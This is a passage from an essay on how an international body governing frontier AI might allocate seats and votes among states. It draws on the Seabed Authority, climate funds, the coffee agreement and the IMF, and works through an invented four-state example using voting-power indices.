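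### Civilians and the governments that use the weapons

Proportional voice works poorly when governments ignore their people's interests, and war makes this problem worse. Russian civilians living near a refinery have an interest in limits on Ukrainian drones, but their government led the opposition to a treaty. In Sudan, both the army and its main opponent use drones. If Sudan's government were given votes for everyone at risk, some of those votes would represent people its own army endangers. A civilian in Gaza is affected by how Israel selects targets but has no say over Israel's vote.

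Governments sometimes share their civilians' interests. People under bombardment may want their army to have the best weapons, including autonomous ones, if those weapons stop the attacks sooner. A Ukrainian family without heat might agree with its defence ministry more than with a campaigner in Geneva. Nobody has asked most civilians what rules they want, and it would be wrong to assume that they always want stricter ones.

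If a trustee held civilians' votes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest for people who cannot represent themselves, the obvious candidate would be the International Committee of the Red Cross, which works with victims on every side. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, has called for a legally binding instrument, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the organisation has no vote in either forum, and giving it one could harm the people it represented. It needs permission from governments and armed groups to visit prisoners and reach the wounded, and they might be less willing to grant permission if the organisation had just voted against them. A guaranteed right to speak and submit proposals to the conference would carry less of that risk.

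## International bodies that already give seats or votes by interest

In the weapons talks, each state had one vote in New York and one veto in Geneva. Some older organisations give states seats or votes according to their interest in the matter. The body that regulates deep-sea mining reserves seats for countries that buy, finance or export metals. Two climate funds reserve seats for small islands and the poorest countries, and an organisation of coffee-trading countries allots votes by how much coffee each one trades. These bodies all use proxies that officials can look up rather than measuring stakes directly, so the fit between voice and stake depends heavily on how accurate the proxy is.

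### The Council of the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, where deposits contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. All its members sit in an Assembly, which elects half of the 36-member Council every two years for four-year terms. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) sets out the groups below. The list of 2026 members is from the Authority's *Election to Fill Vacancies in the Council* (2026).

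| Group | Who qualifies | Seats | Members in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | States with over 2% of world consumption or net imports of these metals | 4 | China, Italy, Japan, Russia |
| Investors | The eight states that have invested most in seabed mining | 4 | France, Germany, India, South Korea |
| Exporters | Major net exporters of the same metals, at least two of them developing states that depend on the exports | 4 | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa |
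| Special interests | Developing states that are, for example, populous, landlocked, islands or very poor | 6 | Bangladesh, Brazil, Jamaica, Lesotho, Nauru, Uganda |
| Regional balance | Any member | 18 | 14 developing states, Norway, Poland, Spain, Britain |

The Council tries to reach consensus first. If it has to vote on a question of substance, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes and fails if a majority of any "chamber" opposes it. The consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber, and the developing states in the last two groups form a fourth. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, points out that three consumers, three investors or three exporters can therefore block a decision. The developing states' chamber now has 20 members, so 11 of them must vote against a decision to block it. Norway, Poland, Spain and Britain belong to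 no chamber and can help block a decision only if there are at least 13 votes against it in total.

Mining plans are hard to stop because they follow a different rule. A commission of experts examines each plan and decides by simple majority. If it recommends approval, the plan goes ahead unless two thirds of the Council reject it, including a majority in every chamber. Two consumers can deny a majority in their chamber of four, so a plan could go ahead even if the Council voted 34 to 2 against it. It also goes ahead if the Council reaches no decision in time, normally 60 days. Because approval is the default, the chambers that can block a new rule can also protect a mining plan. Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) drew attention to this approval rule when a member state planned to sponsor a mining application before the Council had finished the regulations.

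### Who counts as a consumer or an exporter

The Assembly has to establish lists of eligible states before each election, and the Authority's secretariat drafts them. The June drafts (International Seabed Authority, 2026) value five years of consumption at average metal prices, using UN trade statistics and geological surveys. Wolfrum noted in 1995 that nobody had said whether the 2% threshold applied to each metal or to all of them together. Eight member states pass on the combined value of the metals, but the secretariat lists 28 as potential members of the consumer group because it also counts states that pass for a single metal. Namibia is on the list because it imported $353 million of cobalt products in five years. China consumed $729 billion of the four metals over the same period, but each country could hold at most one of the group's seats.

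Trade figures can also be a poor guide to which states have most to lose. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines 71% of the world's cobalt, and seabed mining could lower the price. Congo qualifies as an exporter but had no seat on the Council in 2025 or 2026, though it may not have sought one. Each group nominates its own candidates, usually by rotation, and the rules do not favour the most exposed state. Italy is also on the list of potential exporters, apparently because it shipped $15 million of cobalt ore in five years, but it is not a main producer of any of the four metals.

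Members had to bargain over Council seats from the start because the eligibility rules left much undecided. *New Seabed Authority fails to agree on Council membership* reports that the Assembly ended its session in March 1995 without deciding who would sit on the first Council. Members reached agreement a year later, partly by dividing up the terms. According to the International Seabed Authority (1996), the United States and Russia took two-year terms as consumers, with the option of four more years, while Japan and Britain took four-year terms. The regional groups had claims to 37 seats, one more than the Council has, so four of them agreed to take turns giving one up. The group that gives up a seat may still send a member to speak without a vote.

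The United States owed its place at the International Seabed Authority to a clause reserving a seat for the state that had the largest economy when the Law of the Sea Convention entered into force in November 1994. That state keeps its claim to the seat even if its economy later shrinks, which Wolfrum compares to permanent membership of the Security Council. In 1982, the American delegation had complained that the Authority failed to give a proportionate voice to the nations most affected by its decisions. Developing countries do not seem to have made this argument about AI in September 2026.

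The United States did not join despite the reserved seat. Its provisional membership ended in 1998, and in 2025 a mining company announced that it would apply for permission under American law instead, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The AI developers' home country might likewise decline a guaranteed seat on an AI body if it preferred to act alone.

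The Council's structure also gives states a reason to argue about which body should decide an issue. In 2024 Chile asked the full Assembly to take up a policy on protecting the marine environment. The Star's *Opponents of deep sea mining suffer major setback* (2024) reports that China, Saudi Arabia and the African group, among others, wanted the Council to decide. Chile believed most states supported its draft but withdrew it because the Assembly was working by consensus.

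### Reserved seats on two climate funds

The Green Climate Fund, which states agreed to create in 2010, pays for climate projects in developing countries. Its board has 24 members, half from developed and half from developing countries, with one seat reserved for the least developed countries and one for small island developing states. The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage helps countries deal with harm caused by climate change. Under its 2023 governing instrument, its board has 12 members from developed countries and 14 from developing ones, including two seats for each of these groups. The reserved seats make up 15% of its board, compared with 8% of the Green Climate Fund's.

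Some bodies treat membership in a category as a proxy for a country's stake, so nobody has to estimate how much damage each country will suffer. A UN committee reviews the list of least developed countries every three years, based on income, health and education, and vulnerability to shocks. A country normally has to pass the thresholds at two reviews in a row before it can leave the list. The UN's list of small island developing states has no comparable test, and it includes Singapore, which is richer than many donor countries.

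Small island states have roughly 70 million people and the least developed countries well over a billion, yet each group holds two seats on the loss and damage board. Ignoring the few states that belong to both groups, an islander has about 15 times the representation of someone in a least developed country. Reserved seats like these are closer to weighting by state than by population.

The loss and damage board decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by four fifths of those voting. If every member votes, it takes six to block a decision, so the four members in the reserved seats could not block one without two allies.

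The sharpest dispute was over who could receive money. In the negotiations of 2022 and 2023, developed countries wanted the fund to concentrate on the most vulnerable countries, especially small island states and least developed countries, but other developing countries objected. Pakistan had a strong case because floods in 2022 had affected 33 million people there and caused about $30 billion in damage and losses, yet it belongs to neither group. The final text opened the fund to all developing countries that are particularly vulnerable to climate change and promised the two groups a minimum share. In April 2025 the board set this share at half of the first $250 million. The reserved seats probably helped these states secure it, but may not have been decisive, since developed countries had also wanted to give them priority.

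### Coffee votes

The International Coffee Agreement of 2007 gives 1,000 votes to exporting members as a group and 1,000 to importing members. Each member gets five basic votes, and the rest are divided within each group in proportion to members' average volume of coffee exports or imports over the previous four years. The organisation's council recalculates the votes every year from trade statistics, which certificates of origin for each shipment help to verify. If consensus fails, a decision needs 70% of the votes in each group. Rapkin, Strand and Trevathan (2016), in *Representation and Governance in International Organizations*, call this stakeholder representation, because it groups states by their role in the trade.

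With 40 exporting members, for example, basic votes would take up 200 of the exporters' 1,000. A country with 30% of the exports would then get 245 votes, and one with 0.2% would get 7. Trade volume is like a total stake, since it reflects the size of a country's coffee industry and not how much the country depends on coffee. Burundi long earned most of its export income from coffee, but its share of world coffee trade is tiny, and basic votes make up for this only slightly.

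The equal vote totals for exporters and importers have a better justification. When an agreement raises the price of coffee, importers pay roughly what exporters gain, so both sides have about the same amount of money at stake. Giving priority to the worse off would still favour the exporters, because many growers are poor. With frontier AI, what a developer earns from releasing a model early has no fixed relation to what people elsewhere might lose, so giving developer states and all other states equal totals would be a political compromise rather than a measure of their stakes.

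The most important dispute arose under the earlier 1983 agreement, which also gave exporters and importers 1,000 votes each. Export quotas then limited supply and kept prices up, and changing them required two thirds of the votes on each side. In 1989 the United States and other importers wanted more high-quality coffee from Central America and an end to cheap sales to non-members. Brazil, with about 30% of the total quota, refused to give up enough of its share and needed few allies to block a deal. The council suspended the quotas that July, and prices roughly halved within months. The voting rule had stopped either side from imposing terms on the other, but it did not ensure that they would agree, and the exporters, who were poorer, suffered most from the failure.

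### Why IMF quotas do not measure stakes

Votes at the International Monetary Fund also follow a formula. Each member has a quota, which determines its financial contribution and most of its votes. Rapkin and colleagues explain that since 2008 the quota formula has given half its weight to the size of a country's economy and the rest to its international payments, how much these vary, and its reserves. Basic votes, which are equal for all members, fell from 11.3% of the total in 1944 to about 2% before reforms raised them to 5.5%.

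The IMF's quota formula does not measure how much a decision would change a country's situation. In 2025, Argentina owed about a third of all money members had borrowed from the IMF but had less than 1% of the votes, compared with about 16.5% for the United States. A decision on the conditions of Argentina's loan could affect pensions, taxes and prices throughout that country but would hardly affect most Americans. Lenders do have a stake, because their money is at risk, but the formula almost entirely leaves out the borrower's stake. Rapkin and colleagues call the reasoning behind such systems capacity representation, the idea that members who can contribute more to an organisation's work should have more say in it.

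The quotas are also slow to change. The IMF reviews them every five years or so, but changing them takes 85% of the votes, which gives the United States a veto. The changes members agreed to in 2010 did not take effect until 2016 because Congress was slow to approve them.

Formal votes also don't fully determine who has influence. Stone argues in *Justice, Power, and International Organizations* that the IMF's board has little control, since nearly everything the staff propose passes unanimously. The United States can therefore get its way by influencing the staff or their managers. On Stone's account, powerful countries accept a smaller formal share than their resources would suggest because they can intervene informally when they care most. Powerful states could influence an AI body in the same way if it weighted votes carefully but left testing decisions to its staff.

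Weighting votes on AI by computing power or investment would repeat the IMF's approach. These figures are relatively easy to obtain, and using them would give most of the votes to the states where frontier developers are based. They would reflect very little of what a state that builds no models stands to lose from AI.

### Whether categories harden

A common objection to reserved seats is that their categories reflect the interests that mattered when states wrote the rules, and so exclude states affected by later harms. The Seabed Authority's investor group is good evidence for this. Its list of major investors dates from 1995, when 18 states considered themselves to be in that group. The Secretary-General now writes to them before each election asking for new information, but by June 2026 only three had answered, so the secretariat left the list unchanged. Companies with ties to Nauru and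 Tonga hold exploration contracts, but neither country is on the list. Their absence may be correct, because the test is who invested the money, and a Canadian company owns the Nauru contractor. But after 31 years without an update, nobody can be sure the list shows the largest investors.

The Council has groups for the metals trade and for certain kinds of developing country, but none for states that fear damage to marine life. By July 2026, 46 countries, about a quarter of the membership, supported a moratorium or a pause on deep-sea mining, but they have no chamber of their own. That month the Council extended the Nauru contractor's exploration rights despite criticism from some of its members, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The critics had few grounds for refusing the extension, because the 1994 agreement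 requires one if a contractor has tried in good faith to meet its obligations but could not finish for reasons beyond its control.

Other evidence suggests that these categories can change. South Korea holds an investor seat, although it was not among the eight largest investors that the group agreed on in 1995. Fiji let Nauru take its special-interest seat for 2025 and 2026. Eight countries left the list of least developed countries between 1971 and 2024, and others joined it. Coffee votes change automatically every year. Categories seem to become hard to change mainly when updates depend on the states that already benefit, and much less when an outside committee or a formula updates them on a fixed schedule.

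### Seats, votes and blocking rights for AI

Reserved seats are much easier to create than weighted votes because they only require defining a category of states. Suppose an AI treaty reserved a seat for states that earn more than 5% of their export income from call centres and similar services. An error in estimating a country's share would matter only if it put the country on the wrong side of 5%. If officials estimated the share at 12% when it was really 8%, the country would qualify either way. If votes were proportional to that share, the same error would give the country 50% more votes than it should have.

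The climate funds' country categories fit AI badly, though they would be easy to borrow. The Philippines, India and Kenya are neither small island developing states nor least developed countries, so seats reserved for those groups would miss the main call-centre economies and the data workers in Nairobi. The categories would help poor and small countries take part, which would serve the aim of sufficient voice, but they would not identify the states with the most at stake in AI. An AI body would need its own categories, preferably several, because the states most exposed to job losses differ from those most exposed to military AI.

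Weighted votes would need records like the customs data used for coffee, which don't exist for most AI harms. Fixing each group's total and letting the group divide its own votes could reduce this problem. Wolfrum describes how the International Fund for Agricultural Development gave 600 of its 1,800 votes to each of three groups: the rich countries of the OECD, the oil exporters of OPEC, and other developing states. The third group shared its votes equally, while the other two divided most of theirs by contribution. States would still have to agree on the groups and their totals, but they would not need to compare a Kenyan data worker's loss with a Californian company's.

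A group's right to block would need the most care, because its effect depends on what happens when the groups disagree. Suppose inspectors approved a frontier model and their approval stood unless every group voted to overturn it, as with mining plans. If the developer states had a group of four, two of them could ensure the release against everyone else's wishes. If a release instead needed every group's consent, a majority of any group could stop it, including one that wanted concessions on something else. Neither rule is neutral, but the second is safer where a mistake would be irreversible.

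The 1983 coffee agreement partly guarded against abuse of blocking power. If only a few exporting members or a few importing members blocked a proposal, the council could vote again within days. If only one member on that side still blocked it at the third vote, the proposal passed. A similar rule would let a group of states protect a shared interest in AI without giving any one of them a veto.

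## Dividing votes on a frontier AI rule: a worked example

Negotiators choosing a voting formula would want to know how many votes each state would get and which proposals would pass. The four states below resemble those in the opening example, and all the figures are invented. P hosts AI developers, S exports call-centre work and similar services, M is at war, and I is an island. They vote on the testing rule from the earlier examples and on a levy on AI companies to support workers whom AI has displaced.

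| State | People (millions) | Stake per person in testing | Total stake in testing (millions) | Stake per person in the levy | Total stake in the levy (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 300 | 8 | 2,400 | 1 | 300 |
| S | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 12 | 1,200 |
| M | 40 | 10 | 400 | 2 | 80 |
| I | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Sum | 440.5 | 38 | 3,805 | 21 | 1,583 |

The four states have similar stakes in testing because a loss of control could harm people in all of them. Their stakes in the levy differ much more, since many people in S have jobs that AI could take over, while the levy would cost the average person in P very little.

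### Weights for persons and for states

A person-based weight divides a state's total stake by the sum for all four, so P gets 2,400/3,805, or 63.1%, of the votes on testing. A state-based weight uses the stake per person instead, which gives P 8/38, or 21.1%. Under an equal budget, each state has one vote in total and splits it between the proposals in proportion to its stakes. P would put 8/9 of its vote on testing and 1/9 on the levy. The four states together would put 2.80 votes on testing, and P's 0.89 would be 31.7% of that total.

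| Method | P | S | M | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Population | 68.1% | 22.7% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Testing, person-based | 63.1% | 26.3% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| Testing, state-based | 21.1% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| Testing, equal budget | 31.7% | 16.2% | 29.7% | 22.3% |
| Levy, person-based | 19.0% | 75.8% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Levy, state-based | 4.8% | 57.1% | 9.5% | 28.6% |
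| Levy, equal budget | 9.3% | 45.5% | 13.9% | 31.3% |

Each row adds up to 100%, give or take 0.1 for rounding.

The island's share of the votes on testing depends far more on whether the formula counts people or states than on whether votes are equal or proportional to stakes. Its share is 200 times as large if the formula counts states as it is if the formula counts people. If the formula counts states, moving from equal votes to votes proportional to stakes raises the island's share only from 25% to 26.3%. The opposite is true of S's share of the votes on the levy. Making votes proportional to stakes raises that share from 22.7% to 75.8% if the formula counts people and from 25% to 57.1% if it counts states. Small states and states with concentrated losses may therefore agree that they need more say but disagree about the formula.

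### Which proposals would pass

The next table gives the percentage of votes in favour of each proposal, depending on who opposes it.

| Proposal and opponents | One state, one vote | Population | Person-based | State-based | Equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, P opposed | 75.0% | 31.9% | 81.0% | 95.2% | 90.7% |
| Testing, P opposed | 75.0% | 31.9% | 36.9% | 78.9% | 68.3% |
| Testing, P and M opposed | 50.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 52.6% | 38.5% |

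If only P opposes the levy, it fails when votes are divided by population, with 68% against, but passes under every other method. P's 300 million people would lose 300 million units in total, while the other three states would gain 1,283 million.

If only P opposes testing, the rule fails with person-based weights, because P's loss of 2,400 million units exceeds the others' gain of 1,405 million. The theorem on weighted majorities implies that this is the right result if all units count equally.

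M might join P in opposing the testing rule because M's army wants new targeting software. With an equal budget, the rule would then fail by 1.72 votes to 1.08, since M cares little about the levy and puts most of its vote on testing. S and the island could respond by putting their whole votes on testing, which would then pass by 2 to 1.72. The levy would still pass, with M casting 0.17 of a vote for it and P casting 0.11 against. An equal budget therefore rewards states for predicting how others will vote, so their choices may not reflect their real stakes.

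### Votes and voting power

The best-known gap between voting weight and voting power comes from the European Economic Community. CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council* records that in 1958 France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each in the Community's Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result.

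The statistician Lionel Penrose devised a measure for such cases in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented part of it in 1965. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) explains how the two versions are related. Penrose's measure is the probability that a voter can change the result if everyone else votes yes or no at random. The Banzhaf index divides each voter's probability by the sum of all voters' probabilities, so that the shares add up to 100%.

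With person-based weights on testing, P has 63.1% of the votes. Under a simple majority rule it decides alone, so its Banzhaf index is 100%. If a proposal needs at least two thirds of the votes (2,537 million of the 3,805 million), six combinations of states can pass it.

| States in favour | Votes (millions) | States that could defeat it by switching |
|---|---|---|
| P, S | 3,400 | P, S |
| P, M | 2,800 | P, M |
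| P, S, M | 3,800 | P |
| P, S, I | 3,405 | P, S |
| P, M, I | 2,805 | P, M |
| P, S, M, I | 3,805 | P |

The last column has ten entries. P appears six times, S and M twice each, and the island never, so their indices are 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%. S has two and a half times as many votes as M but no more power, because P needs one of them to pass the rule and either is enough.

The same method gives the following indices for the other weights, in the order P, S, M, I.

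| Weights | Simple majority | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, person-based | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 60, 20, 20, 0 |
| Testing, state-based | 0, 33, 33, 33 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| Levy, person-based | 0, 100, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 0, 0 |
| Levy, state-based | 0, 100, 0, 0 | 0, 60, 20, 20 |

State-based weights on testing produce the strangest result. They give P 21.1% of the votes, only slightly less than an equal share, but no power under simple majority, because any two of the other states have 20 of the 38 votes, while P and one partner have only 18. This excludes P's 300 million people from the decision. Person-based weights also leave the island with no power, though it has far fewer people.

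Felsenthal and Machover warn against using the Banzhaf index to compare different voting rules. With state-based weights on testing, each state has an index of 25% whether a proposal needs two thirds of the votes or all of them. But the probability that a given state can change the result falls from 3/8 under the two-thirds rule to 1/8 under unanimity. The index doesn't reflect this loss because it is the same for all four states.

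They also explain why the Banzhaf index suits this kind of decision better than its main rival, the Shapley–Shubik index. If states join the supporters one at a time, a state's Shapley–Shubik score is the share of all possible orders in which its votes complete the number needed. With person-based weights and a two-thirds threshold for the testing rule, the scores are 67%, 17%, 17% and 0%. Shapley and Shubik wanted to estimate how the winners of a vote would share a fixed prize, but a testing rule has no such prize, because it makes losers as well as winners safer or poorer.

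Both indices leave out diplomacy, money and dependence on other countries' technology. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal power under a voting rule to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful. Even with a Banzhaf index of zero, P could still put pressure on the other three.

The two-thirds rule needs a justification. Barberà and Jackson weight countries by their expected net gains, but find that the best threshold depends on whether supporters of a change usually gain as much as opponents lose. If opponents typically lose twice as much as supporters gain, two thirds is the right threshold. That may be a fair assumption for some taxes on companies, but the island could argue the reverse for testing, since failing to adopt a good rule might be worse than adopting a bad one. Where certified stakes measure gains and losses on the particular proposal, a simple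 majority of weighted votes maximises the total net gain, and a higher threshold would block some beneficial rules.

### Square-root weights

Counting people does not have to mean giving a state with 600 times as many people 600 times as many votes. Penrose was interested in assemblies where each country sends one delegate, who votes as most of that country's people wish. A citizen then has an effect only if she changes her country's majority and her delegate's vote changes the assembly's decision. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, set out the argument. If a country has n voters who each say yes or no independently and with equal probability, one of them decides its majority only when all the others split evenly. For large n, the probability of this is about

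√(2 / (πn))

If everyone in the example voted, a person in P would decide P's majority about once in 21,700 votes, and an islander would decide the island's about once in 890. The islander is about 24.5 times as likely to be decisive at home, which is the square root of the population ratio, 600. To make up for this, P's delegate should have 24.5 times the power of the island's. This is the square-root rule, which Poland supported for the European Union in 2007 (Maaser and Napel, 2009, *More on Equal Representation in Two-Tier Voting Systems*).

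Allocating votes by the square root of population would give P 50.4% of the votes, S 29.1%, M 18.4% and I 2.1%. P would again decide everything alone under simple majority. Penrose's rule concerns voting power rather than vote share, and the two match closely only in assemblies with many members and no dominant one.

The square-root rule also assumes that people in the same country are no more likely to agree with one another than with foreigners. If everyone in S wants the levy, its delegate's vote represents 100 million people with the same interest, and plain proportionality is better. Maaser and Napel cite research on real elections in which larger electorates produced only slightly closer results. This suggests weighting votes by population raised to a power of about 0.9, which would give P about 316 times the island's votes. They also find that square-root rules don't carry over to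 thresholds above 50%, which a treaty would probably have.

Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, study how much agreement within countries it takes to overturn the square-root rule for decisions on a scale, such as how many weeks a test should last. In their model, each delegate supports the middle view in their own country. If people's views are independent, the middle view in a large country hardly varies, so its delegate is more often in the middle of the assembly, where the decision falls. Square-root weights compensate smaller countries for this. But the result changes if people in each country also share a national influence on their views, even one whose variance is only one ten-thousandth of that among individuals. By the paper's formula, P's advantage over the island from being in the middle then drops from a factor of 24.5 to 1.02, and weights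 should be almost exactly proportional to population.

Views on the levy would probably follow national lines, because jobs in S depend on the same industry. Cautious and optimistic people might disagree about testing within every country, which makes square-root votes easier to defend. But even a slight national tendency would favour proportional votes, and governments that are at war or have large AI companies would probably create such a tendency.

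The remedy Kurz and his co-authors proposed in 2018 is to choose votes so that each delegate's Shapley–Shubik index, rather than its number of votes, is proportional to population. Four states are too few for this, because in a body of four the index is either zero or at least 1/12. The island, with 0.1% of the people, would have either no power or at least 8.3% of it.

### How much one wrong figure matters

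Estimates of the stakes will contain errors, but not all errors would change who has power. With person-based weights and simple majority, P decides on testing alone as long as its stake is above 4.68 units per person. Its estimated stake is 8, so P would still decide if that estimate were 40% too high. If the true stake were 4, P would have 46.1% of the votes, S 38.4% and M 15.4%. Any two of them could then pass the rule, so each would have a third of the power. S has an even larger margin for error on the levy, where its estimated stake is 12 and it decides alone unless the true stake is below 3.83.

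Stake-based weights are more sensitive to small changes because the stakes are closer together. If P's stake in testing is 9 instead of 8, P still has no power under simple majority. If it is 11, P can win with any one partner, and the others can win without P only if all three vote together. As P's stake rises from 9 to 11, its share of the votes grows only from 23.1% to 26.8%, but its Banzhaf index jumps from 0% to 50%.

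A disagreement inside P could matter more than any of these errors. Suppose 55% of its people would each lose 8 units from testing and 45% would each gain 8. Barberà and Jackson's method subtracts the gains from the losses, so P's weight would be based on a net loss of 0.8 units per person. P would then have only 14.6% of the votes, and the rule would pass easily despite its objection.

### Who would certify the stakes

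Governments could report their own stakes, but they would have an incentive to exaggerate. A government that supports testing wants the rule to pass whether it stands to gain 2 units or 20. If reporting a larger number made the rule more likely to pass, every supporter would report the largest number allowed. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) states the general result for a single yes-or-no vote without side payments: honesty is each member's best strategy only if the intensity a member reports does not, on average, affect its chance of success.

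They also find a partial exception for groups of at least three whose rules may not single out members by name. In their example, two members would each gain 10 or lose 100 from a change, while the third would gain or lose only 1. The best rule that counts only yes and no votes requires unanimity and produces an expected total gain of about 2.6. A rule that also uses how much members say they stand to gain or lose can nearly double this, mainly by approving the change when the first two gain 10 and the third loses 1. But it works only if everyone knows how likely each member is to have each stake, and states that disagree about the danger of AI don't know this.

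A treaty could name the states and give them different weights in advance. Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, find that when members must have no incentive to misreport their preferences, the rule that maximises total welfare is a weighted majority. Each member's weight is its expected gain if its preferred option wins. *Efficient Voting with Penalties* finds that the best rule remains a weighted majority even when the designer may impose penalties, such as fines. Someone other than the states themselves should therefore estimate their stakes before the vote.

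This would move exaggeration from the ballot to the estimates. S could overturn P's objection to testing by persuading the certifiers to put its stake at 20 instead of 10. With person-based weights, the island would have to exaggerate more than 200-fold to do the same. With state-based weights, it could increase its share of power from a third to a half just by raising its figure from 10 to 13, provided the others stayed honest. Certifiers would therefore need to watch small states much more closely under state-based weights.

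No existing institution is an obvious choice for this work. The UN's Scientific Panel has members from many countries, but its reports must not prescribe policy, and governments would fight harder over its appointments if its estimates determined their votes. Britain's AI Security Institute can test frontier models but belongs to a government with its own stake in the outcome. The ILO and IMF could supply employment figures for the levy, but they have no special knowledge of how far testing would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

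It would be reasonable for statisticians to estimate jobs and incomes, and for technical experts to estimate the effect of tests. Governments would agree beforehand how to compare a lost livelihood with a given reduction in danger, because that comparison is a value judgement. The certifiers could then publish a range for each stake and recalculate the result across that range, much as *The Axiom of Consent* recommends for different scales.

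### Voting on both proposals at once

Suppose P opposes both proposals and the other three states support both. If all four vote on the proposals as a single package, P's stake is 9 units per person, S's is 22, M's is 12 and the island's is 16.

| State | Testing (millions) | Levy (millions) | Package (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −2,400 | −300 | −2,700 |
| S | +1,000 | +1,200 | +2,200 |
| M | +400 | +80 | +480 |
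| I | +5 | +3 | +8 |
| Sum | −995 | +983 | −12 |

With person-based weights, testing fails and the levy passes if the states vote on them separately. If they are combined, the package fails by 2,700 to 2,688, so bundling deprives displaced workers in S of a levy they would otherwise have won. The package would pass if P's stake in testing were below 7.96 instead of 8, and nobody could estimate a stake in frontier AI to within that half a percent.

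Bundling makes no difference under the other voting rules. The package passes by 50 to 9 with state-based weights and by 3 to 1 with one vote each, as both proposals do separately. S would therefore have a good reason to insist on separate votes only under person-based weights.

Linking many decisions can make governments more honest about their stakes. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) considers many independent copies of the same kind of decision. Each participant must make claims that match how often it is expected to have each level of stake. If forecasts suggested that S would have a large stake in 20 of 100 votes, S could claim one only 20 times, and would do best to save these claims for the votes that mattered most to it. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a detail of the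 argument but confirms that the share of false claims shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

A package of two very different proposals is far too small for this. A permanent AI body that voted on hundreds of technical standards might come closer, although its decisions would hardly be independent. Someone would still have to forecast how often each state should have a large stake.

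### A minimum share or reserved seats

A guaranteed minimum share is a simpler way to protect small states. For example, each of the four states could get 10% of the votes, with the other 60% divided according to person-based stakes.

| Proposal | P | S | M | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 47.8% | 25.8% | 16.3% | 10.1% |
| Levy | 21.4% | 55.5% | 13.0% | 10.1% |

P can no longer decide on testing by itself. It needs one partner, and the other three can pass the rule together with 52.2% of the votes. The island now has a sixth of the voting power, as much as S or M. But S still controls the levy, and the minimum share per member would have to be about 12.7% to prevent that. A body with 193 members could not guarantee each of them 10%. If it divided 40% of its votes equally, each member's minimum would be about 0.2%.

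In *Optimal Apportionment*, Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2012) argue for such protection without relying on states being equal. They assume that each additional success matters less to people who already win most votes. Suppose each country is equally likely to favour either side. If votes are proportional to population and one country has more than half of the population, its people always win, while the others win only when they agree with it, which is half the time. In the example, a rule that let the other three states defeat P by uniting would reduce P's success rate from 100% to 87.5% and raise theirs from 50% to 62.5%.

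P has 300 million people and the others have 140.5 million, so the change improves total welfare only if the gain to each person outside P is worth more than 2.1 times the loss to each person inside it. If the value of success rises with its square root, the gain is worth only 1.3 times the loss, and P should keep full control. Small states can use this argument only if they show that being outvoted repeatedly is considerably worse than the square root implies.

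Reserved seats would avoid the need to certify stakes. Under a minimum share, stakes would still determine 60% of the votes, so they would have to be certified. A council for the levy could have two seats for service exporters and one each for developer states, states at war and islands. The service exporters would then lose a vote only if the other three groups united against them.

But fixed seats do not reflect the size of a harm. S would have the same two seats whether AI displaced 1% of its workers or 30%. If only S wanted the levy, it would lose by 3 seats to 2, even though its people would gain 1,200 million units and everyone else would lose 383 million.
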